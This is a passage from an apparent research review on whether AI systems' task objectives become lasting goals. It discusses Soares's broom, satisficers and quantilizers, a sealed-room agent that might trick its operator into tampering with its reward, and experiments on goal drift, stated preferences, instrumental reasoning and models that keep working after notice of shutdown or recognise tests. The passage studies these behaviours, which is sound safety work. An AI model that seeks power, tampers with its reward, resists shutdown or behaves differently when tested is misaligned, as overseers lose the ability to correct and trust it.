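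Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score, and a full cauldron earns the maximum, so extra water earns nothing. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water if it has resources to spare, because the cauldron might have a leak and more water raises the probability that it is full.

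When the broom is 99.9% sure of success, it can gain at most another 0.1% of the task's value. A step that removes all the remaining doubt is worth taking if its drawbacks are smaller than that gain, and a step that removes half the doubt is worth half as much. If steps that reduce the doubt have no drawbacks, there is no limit to how much effort is worthwhile.

Even a very small penalty for each recount changes this. Suppose each recount by the paperclip system corrects nine in ten of the remaining errors and carries a penalty equal to 0.00001 of the task's value.

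| Recount | Chance of success afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.00089 |
| Second | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |
| Third | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000001 |

The system recounts twice and stops. If the penalty for each recount were a thousand times smaller, it would recount five times. In practice, checking with the same camera would soon stop helping, and removing the remaining doubt would require new equipment. A system with a real penalty for effort would therefore stop sooner, while a system with no such penalty would go on to acquire the equipment.

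Drastic steps also put the task at risk. If the system seized a data centre to check its count, people might fight back and destroy the paperclips. Even if the seizure would otherwise make success certain, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the paperclips were below 0.1%. So a tiny doubt can justify an extreme plan only if the system could carry it out with almost no risk.

People who expect a modest task to produce extreme effort assume that the agent maximizes its probability of success and that little else affects its score. Tarsney makes the first assumption too, since his theorems about power cover expected utility maximizers, whatever their final goals. People who expect the agent to stop assume that its score correctly counts the downsides of continuing. A broom that is penalized for the time it takes, but not for water damage, might still flood the workshop if that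 were the quickest way to be sure the task was done. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's warning that an optimizer will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

Grace pointed out that real agents can't maximize exactly, but a limit on computing power is different from a penalty for using it. Soares's broom searches only as well as its resources allow, and it still uses whatever it has left over. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, planning time reduces an agent's utility, so the agent stops when more planning would lose more utility than it gained. The penalty doesn't account for damage the plan might do.

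In a 2026 online discussion, Jemal Young noted that developers already train models to be helpful and that these models "stop just fine". Young added that the idea of an agent maximizing to reduce its uncertainty had no empirical support so far. This is a reason to doubt that training produces such maximizers by default, though a model with few resources to spare would have little chance to act like one.

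### What a deadline leaves open

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a definition of "task" that would exclude the broom's goal. According to *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, a goal is a task only if an agent can satisfy it as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited part of space and for a limited time. This is stricter than the definition of a task-scoped objective, which only has to end.

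Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a task in this sense, because more space, time and effort would always produce more of them. The entry then considers a broom that must have the cauldron at least 90% full by 1pm. This goal may still reward unlimited effort, even though it looks like a task because it concerns one cauldron, ends at a fixed time and has a maximum score that seems easy to reach. The broom's confidence that the cauldron will be full enough never reaches exactly 100%, so for every plan there may be a slightly better one that takes more effort.

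The deadline limits the broom's time, but not how much effort it makes before 1pm or whether it leaves the workshop. It also doesn't prevent lasting damage, just as the coding agent's five o'clock deadline didn't protect the company's backups.

A deadline is still useful. Bostrom's system could check its paperclips forever because its goal has no deadline. If the goal were to have a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the system did after midnight could affect whether it had succeeded.

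Yudkowsky's solution is to let the broom carry out any plan that has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, without counting plans with a higher chance as better. It can then find an adequate plan, follow it and stop. But every part of the system would need limits like this. A component that tried to make memory use as efficient as possible could become an open-ended optimizer inside a system with a modest goal.

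*Task AGI*, a related entry, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would follow a series of such limited orders and could ask its users questions before and during each job. Telling it how to cure cancer without harmful side effects would be difficult, but perhaps easier than describing everything that people value. According to the entry, this approach might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

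### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means accepting any option that meets some standard rather than looking for the best one. The 95% rule is an example. It permits the broom to carry a few buckets and stop, but also to flood the building, which might fill the cauldron with near certainty. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the broom will choose.

A satisficer might accept a plan to create a maximizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer, which would do at least as well by the same measure. Commenters replied that a satisficer with an adequate plan has no need to change.

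A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer does need to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is too low. If she turned herself into a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the nine and get ten, and her expected total would be exactly nine.

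BruceyB admits that the example is contrived, and Sally could avoid the problem by choosing a complete strategy at the start and sticking to it. A simpler danger is that a satisficer might build a separate machine to do its work and leave it running after the target is met. *Soft optimizer*, another entry in Yudkowsky's series, explains that a satisficer may approve of building a maximizer just as it may approve of building another satisficer.

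Giving up maximization doesn't remove every tendency to seek power, either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simple version of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. A maximizer then chooses death, but swapping death's value with that of either fruit makes survival the best choice. So two ways of assigning these values favour survival for each one that favours death. A player that picks an ending at random, rather than maximizing, also survives two times in three.

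The result covers many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing an agent's settings can redirect it in this way. But "power" here means keeping more options open, which is much less than taking control of humanity. Whether a satisficer takes power depends largely on how many adequate plans involve doing so and how it chooses among them.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes quantilization, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for how an agent could choose an action. Designers start with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as one based on how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%, keeping their original relative probabilities.

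Suppose one in a million of the ways people would fill a cauldron floods the building, and that way has the highest expected score. A maximizer would flood the building every time. A quantilizer that chose at random from the top 1% would do so at most once in 10,000 attempts, because discarding the other 99% makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely. For the same reason, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of choosing an ordinary action at random. If it used the top 10%, the limit would be ten times. The quantilizer would also rarely build a maximizer to fill the cauldron, because people rarely do.

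These limits are only as good as the distribution of ordinary actions. If that distribution already includes a serious risk of catastrophe, multiplying the risk by 100 could be disastrous. The increase can also compound over repeated choices. If an agent separately picks from the top 1% at each step, a particular sequence of two actions can become 10,000 times as likely, and a sequence of five ten billion times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

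*Soft optimizer* raises the opposite problem, that a quantilizer may fall short when ordinary actions are very unlikely to produce good results. If hardly any ordinary action would lead to a cure for a disease, picking from the top 1% of them is unlikely to find a cure. The method is best suited to jobs that people can almost do already.

A mathematical result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also supports holding back. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless people supply an astronomical amount of information about the measure. An agent with tight enough limits on its capabilities can still use the imperfect measure to achieve more than people do today.

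Designers could also penalize side effects directly. But an agent that maximized a score with this penalty might take strange and extreme steps to remove every trace of its influence. *Soft optimizer* therefore recommends combining a small goal, limited optimization and a penalty for side effects, in the hope that an agent asked to paint one car pink would paint it and stop.

### Danger in the plan itself

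In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that the real danger lies in any sequence of actions powerful enough to achieve a very hard result, rather than in the agent. Yudkowsky took a similar view in a debate with Richard Ngo.

Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain on a computer. Each plan's probability of being picked depends on its length. He thinks carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. Such a difficult project would usually require knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Plans are also more likely to work if they involve gathering resources and removing threats, and people use resources and pose a threat.

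The strongest argument that lasting goals don't matter is that, as long as somebody carries out the plan, it is just as dangerous if the system that produced it has no goals and forgets it immediately.

The argument depends heavily on how much seizing resources would improve a plan's chances of success. Suppose one plan in ten involves seizing resources on a dangerous scale, and one in 1,000 of these plans works. If only one in a million of the other plans works, about 99% of the successful plans are dangerous. But if one in 2,000 of the others works, the dangerous share falls to about 18%.

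Bensinger's thought experiment selects plans only for success, though the chosen plan need not be the one most likely to succeed. Selecting this way favours any step that makes success more likely. In reality, people could also reject plans for their side effects, but only if they recognized those effects, and a plan beyond the ability of any human scientist might be very hard to check.

Bensinger thinks current methods will produce AI systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he doesn't think the systems literally pick plans at random. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that training favours simple networks, so the networks it produces aren't a random sample of all those that perform well. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show whether a simple network's plans would be safe.

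### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that maximizes its reward but, in the long run, has no incentive to seek power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

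The agent tries to maximize its reward only for the current episode. It might persuade the operator to do something outside the room, but the rewards for that episode are final by the time the operator leaves, so the agent can't benefit from anything outside before its deadline. The broom, by contrast, could use the whole world until its 1pm deadline.

This reasoning works only if the agent understands its situation correctly. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number a particular memory cell ends up holding, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into arranging for someone to change that number later. This belief and the correct one could both fit everything the agent had seen, as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

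Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that also tracks events outside the room should need more memory. They prove that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will very probably settle permanently on models that give it no reason to interfere outside the room. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during training.

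The safety proof requires several assumptions:

- The agent starts with a set of possible models that includes a perfectly accurate one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that would give it a reason to interfere outside needs more memory than the true model.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody tampers with the computer.

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The evidence for the second is limited. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory, which fits the general idea but doesn't test the assumption.

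The proof also doesn't cover how the agent will behave before it settles on a safe model. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They admit that this argument is informal, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, also makes only informal claims about this early period.

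If the assumptions hold, even an agent that maximizes its reward can have no incentive to seek power over people outside the room. This doesn't depend on setting the right penalty for harm the agent might do there, because causing that harm can't increase its reward. But the result doesn't address Bensinger's argument about plans, because the operator can still carry a plan out of the room, and the agent's reward depends on how convincing the plan is rather than whether it is safe.

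Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think people could learn from such failures. If a proposal turned out to be faulty, operators could return with a better understanding of the problem and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. That could work well when a faulty plan wastes a year of research, but if a plan could kill everyone, the operators would have to find the fault before anyone carried it out.

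## What experiments show about how long models' goals last

In arguments about brooms and sealed rooms, the agent's goal is given, but researchers have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour or from the activity inside its network. They can look for two kinds of lasting goal: goals from a prompt that keep shaping the model's choices after they should have lapsed, and preferences that no prompt supplied and that appear in every session.

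### Keeping an assigned goal until the job is done

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models keep a goal through a long job. They put four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before everything else, they told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of the two goals. Every simulated quarter, the model received new prices and traded. It also received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch.

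The researchers measured "goal drift" by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. Adding a few sentences saying that the stated goal was the model's only goal greatly reduced drift in every model.

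This test measures consistency and whether a target lasts until the plan is finished. Even the minimal reading normally requires a target to last that long. The test can't show that a goal outlives its task, because the task is still going on.

A second experiment came closer to that question. The prompt gave low emissions as the real goal but told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The model had to detect when the fund reached that size and switch to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after that point, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

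A goal that should have ended still affected what most of the models did. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the model had written during the first phase with random strings. The more of these strings a model had in its history, the more it drifted, even though random strings don't express a desire for profit or any other goal. When they instead filled the same space with one long, repetitive message, most models drifted much less. The models therefore seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

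Newer models do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure, and with an explicit prompt, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. When they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

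Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told models to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical need. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this setting recovered well. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a portfolio.

Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal when the trading prompt didn't say that the model had to reinvest the money in its existing stocks, but it followed this requirement consistently when the prompt stated it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026 review, concludes that testers still lack a general criterion for goal drift and that telling it apart from reasonable adaptation is an open problem.

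### Old behaviour without an old goal

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a goal outlasts its instruction. Each model managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran the simulation for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

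Another of their tests makes it unlikely that Claude had a lasting attachment to profit, though its behavior in the first test looks like one. In this test, the system prompt asked for profit and the user message immediately after it asked for low emissions. The standard version of Claude, which had kept pursuing profit in the first test, now consistently dropped it. A lasting preference for profit should have shown up both times. The difference probably comes from the 15 quarters of profitable trades in Claude's history in the first test, or from the way the new instruction arrived. Starting a fresh session with only the edited prompt would help to show which, because a goal that existed only in the transcript would disappear with it.

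Models also keep acting when the description of their task is removed. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from partway through simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept the record of earlier actions. The five models they tested could ask what the task was, but GPT-5.6-Sol took an action instead in 81% of its responses in the household simulation, 37% in the science one and 95% in the shopping one. In the household simulation, it acted 99.7% of the time when the record suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when the next step was unclear.

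Training can strengthen this habit. Liu and colleagues trained several smaller models to imitate records of successful tasks. At various points in training, they gave the models a situation from one task with instructions from another, chosen so that the next action in the record was wrong under the new instructions. In most settings, the models became more likely to take that action as training went on. One model correctly stated that it should put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Somebody who saw only the action might have concluded that the model had a lasting preference for putting things in drawers.

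The likely reason is that a model can predict the next action in a record either by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence, and training rewards both equally. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for predictions that became less sensitive to the task. In one model, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside the language model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B as it wrote short programs with two to four parts. Drawing on Bratman's account of intention, they searched for an internal state that forms before the model acts, allows for different ways of acting, and lasts until the action is complete.

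The researchers found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output represents the next part of the program. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before that part began, they could turn this output into a description that at least partly matched the upcoming code more than 90% of the time. When they inserted the output into a program in another language, the model wrote at least part of the same operation there up to 96% of the time, depending on where they had recorded the output. The heads therefore represent something more general than the next few words.

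This representation lasts while the model writes that part of the program and fades towards the end. A network of this type can't carry an internal state forward through a long stretch of text, so Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out its current sub-goal by comparing the instructions in the prompt with what it has written so far. When they changed what the heads took from the instructions while the model was halfway through one part, it began writing a different part, as their proposal predicts.

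If they are right, this model's objective lasts only as long as the text that specifies it, so it is very close to a task-scoped objective. But their main results concern one model and a few lines of code at a time. They also looked for goals that came from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences that training might have put in the network.

### Preferences that no prompt supplied

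Every session with a model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a preference in the weights would survive the end of any task. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, from a list of 500, including receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property.

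They then checked whether a single scale could account for the answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

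The scale fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence of consistency. It is also some evidence of persistence, because the researchers sampled each answer independently, so a model couldn't have stayed consistent by copying its earlier answers. The outcomes were states of the world, but the experiment recorded only the models' stated preferences between them, and the answers had no consequences.

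Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The researchers take this to mean that such models put considerable weight on the distant future. But if GPT-4o acted on these weights, it would have a fairly long time horizon and keep changing its plans, because a hyperbolic curve doesn't meet Strotz's condition for sticking to a plan.

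The researchers then described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the original preference was stronger. That resembles goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Later work suggests that the rankings depend partly on what else the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these with their answers to a bare question. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the order within a category often changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives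 in two different regions, also often changed, with a median shift of a factor of 2.47.

In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their cultures were. For each trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared a model's choices between each pair of writing contexts, for a total of 60 comparisons per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly in 33 of them, and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 15. Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to make a model's preferences less dependent on context, although Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent when asked a bare question.

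A preference can also be stable without motivating anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings. A fitted scale predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. The model had ranked this outcome highly in some cases and near the bottom in others. Other models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised.

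The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. They also took the sponsor into account, producing worse work when success would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor.

This weakens the case that the rankings are goals. A person who could bring about an outcome they wanted by writing a better essay would usually try harder. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but that would make it harder to explain why harmful causes had an effect. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the poor work may reflect a learned aversion to helping with harm rather than a preference about what happens in the world.

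*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes other work from the same year in which models also often didn't act on the values they reported. The preferences that researchers inferred from models' behaviour in that work were only moderately coherent.

### Whether failures follow a pattern

If a model had a lasting goal that conflicted with its instructions, one might expect it to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far failures follow such a pattern. They usually gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

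error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. The difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same problem were more incoherent than shorter ones, even though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

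Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, AI systems would often fail to carry out long plans to gain power.

However, a model can be less erratic than another and still score as more incoherent on this measure. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.40, half of it from variance, and a better model has a total error of 0.10, with 80% from variance. The better model scores as more incoherent, but its variance is only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the first, so it would probably be better at carrying out a long plan. Averaging several answers can also reduce variance. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

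The study measures consistency between attempts at one task, so it gives no direct evidence about persistence or time horizons. Its problems had known answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing on those problems. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve.

### Instrumental reasoning during training

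A model could also learn during training to reason about power without having any lasting goal of its own. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the InstrumentalEval test to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers released from different stages of its training. Each of the test's 76 scenarios gives the model a goal. Another model, GPT-4o, then scores the answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, such as deception or attempts to avoid shutdown, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as positive.

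OLMo-3 first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce answers like the better one in each of many pairs. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. The rate of positives rose during the second stage, peaked early in the third and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

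To see how much the scores depended on the judge, Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers. On average, the two judges agreed about 69% of the time on whether an answer was positive.

| Stage of training | Positives according to GPT-4o | Agreement between the judges | GPT-4o's average score | Average gap between the judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0.303 | 0.303 |
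| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 64.5% | 0.387 | 0.375 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 0.420 | 0.401 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 0.287 | 0.286 |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88.2% | 0.224 | 0.224 |

Alparslan and colleagues call this agreement moderate and advise caution about the absolute rates, but the problem may be more serious. At every stage in the table, the judges disagreed about almost exactly as many answers as GPT-4o had marked positive, and the average gap between their scores was almost the same as GPT-4o's average score. This would happen if Gemini had scored nearly every answer close to zero. In that case, the whole rise and fall comes from GPT-4o's judgments, and a researcher using only Gemini would have found almost no instrumental reasoning at any stage.

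If GPT-4o's judgments are right, the final drop is probably real. Thirteen scenarios changed from positive to negative between the first version and the last, and only three changed the other way. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for the drop, but all are below 0.05.

Even then, the test doesn't directly measure any of the four properties in the demanding reading. Each scenario supplies a goal, and the model only has to describe what it would do. In one, the goal is to make a climate conference succeed, and the model has to describe any steps that people might not immediately notice. A positive answer shows that the model can connect concealment with a goal it has just received, but not that it would still have the goal in its next conversation.

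The result does count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes this kind of reasoning more common. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that tasks with checkable answers give a model little direct reason to gain resources or protect itself.

### Shutdown and unfinished work

In tests that Thorstad discusses, some models kept working after notice that they would be shut down, and clearer instructions mostly ended this behavior. A model with a lasting goal of survival might behave this way, but so might one whose only goal was to finish its task, since shutdown would leave the task incomplete. The effect of clearer instructions fits both explanations, because they could have clarified to a task-bound model that stopping was part of the task, or they could have outweighed a weak goal of survival.

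To test whether a model resists shutdown in order to finish its task or to keep running, researchers could compare two conditions. In one, they would let the model finish its task and then tell it that it was about to be shut down. In the other, they would cancel the task halfway through but keep the model running for other work. A model that aimed to finish its task would resist the cancellation and accept the shutdown, while one that aimed to keep running would do the opposite. The instructions would have to be equally clear in both conditions.

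The results of Liu and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the model was continuing a familiar sequence of actions without any goal. Researchers could check this by blanking out the task description before announcing the shutdown. If the model still carried on, neither the task nor a goal of survival would be needed to explain its behavior.

### Situations outside the tests

If a model accepts shutdown in all of 300 independent trials, researchers can be about 95% confident that it would resist less than 1% of the time in situations drawn from the same range. They can't extend that figure to other situations. For example, a model might have a preference that affects its behaviour only when it controls a large budget, and trials without one would not reveal it. This is a practical concern because changing the surrounding writing task was enough to shift the preferences that Trhlik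 and colleagues measured.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Menon and colleagues found signs of this in some of their transcripts and suggest that it could have affected which instructions the models followed. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind won't show much about how it behaves the rest of the time.

Looking inside the network could help, because it doesn't rely on the model's behavior or statements. Sen Sharma and colleagues developed their method on ordinary code, but report that it also gave informative descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions. But the method decodes what the network represents at a particular moment, so researchers would still have to find a situation in which the goal was active.

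## Whether longer tasks turn task objectives into lasting goals

An AI system that runs a factory for ten years on one assignment has a task-scoped objective, because the assignment ends. But ten years is long enough to gain and use power. So the choice between the minimal and demanding readings matters most when tasks are short, and it could matter less as people assign longer ones.

### Demand for long tasks

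Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people and institutions have long-term aims, such as running companies, managing scientific experiments and achieving political results, and that they will want AI systems to take over the work. In a footnote, he quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks advice is only a substitute for what people really want. Branwen's example is a driver who would rather be at the destination, without having driven, than get good directions from Google Maps.

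Convenience is another reason to build systems that stay with one customer. Carlsmith points out that a single personal assistant is easier to use than separate ones for email, scheduling, travel and research. Such an assistant would need to track the customer's plans from month to month, but the plans would still be the customer's.

Demand may be lower than this suggests. Specialized tools often work better than general ones. The best cameras and flashlights, for example, are better than the ones in a phone. Carlsmith also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI system will need for a task. Many of the tasks people want done are also short, as he said in 2025.

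Companies already sell agents that work without waiting for a request. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story on its product site, describes Devin, Cognition's coding agent, which can watch a team's chat channel and start on a problem before anyone asks, or monitor a live system and investigate when something goes wrong. Silas Alberti of Cognition expects 90% of agent sessions to start without a request within a year or two. Both companies profit from that prediction, so it is better evidence of what they hope to sell than of what customers will buy. The monitoring goes on indefinitely, but it consists of many short jobs. In each session Alberti describes, the agent finds a problem, reads the code and sends someone a fix.

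### How long bounded tasks have become

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and has little to do with how far ahead an objective extends. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour time horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours, and it wouldn't have to care about anything that happened later.

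METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued from 40 hours, models would reach 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a year of human work, in the summer of 2028.

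However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Difficulty rose more steadily outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, but this may not hold for tasks that take a year.

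Models also do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result. Those tasks have an obvious finishing point, unlike running a company.

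### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A mathematical project from August 2026 shows how much work can go into a task with a definite end. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and mathematicians had expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running a Claude model did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which parts to prioritize.

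The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof and choose one.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance, that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the earlier run. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The surrounding software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

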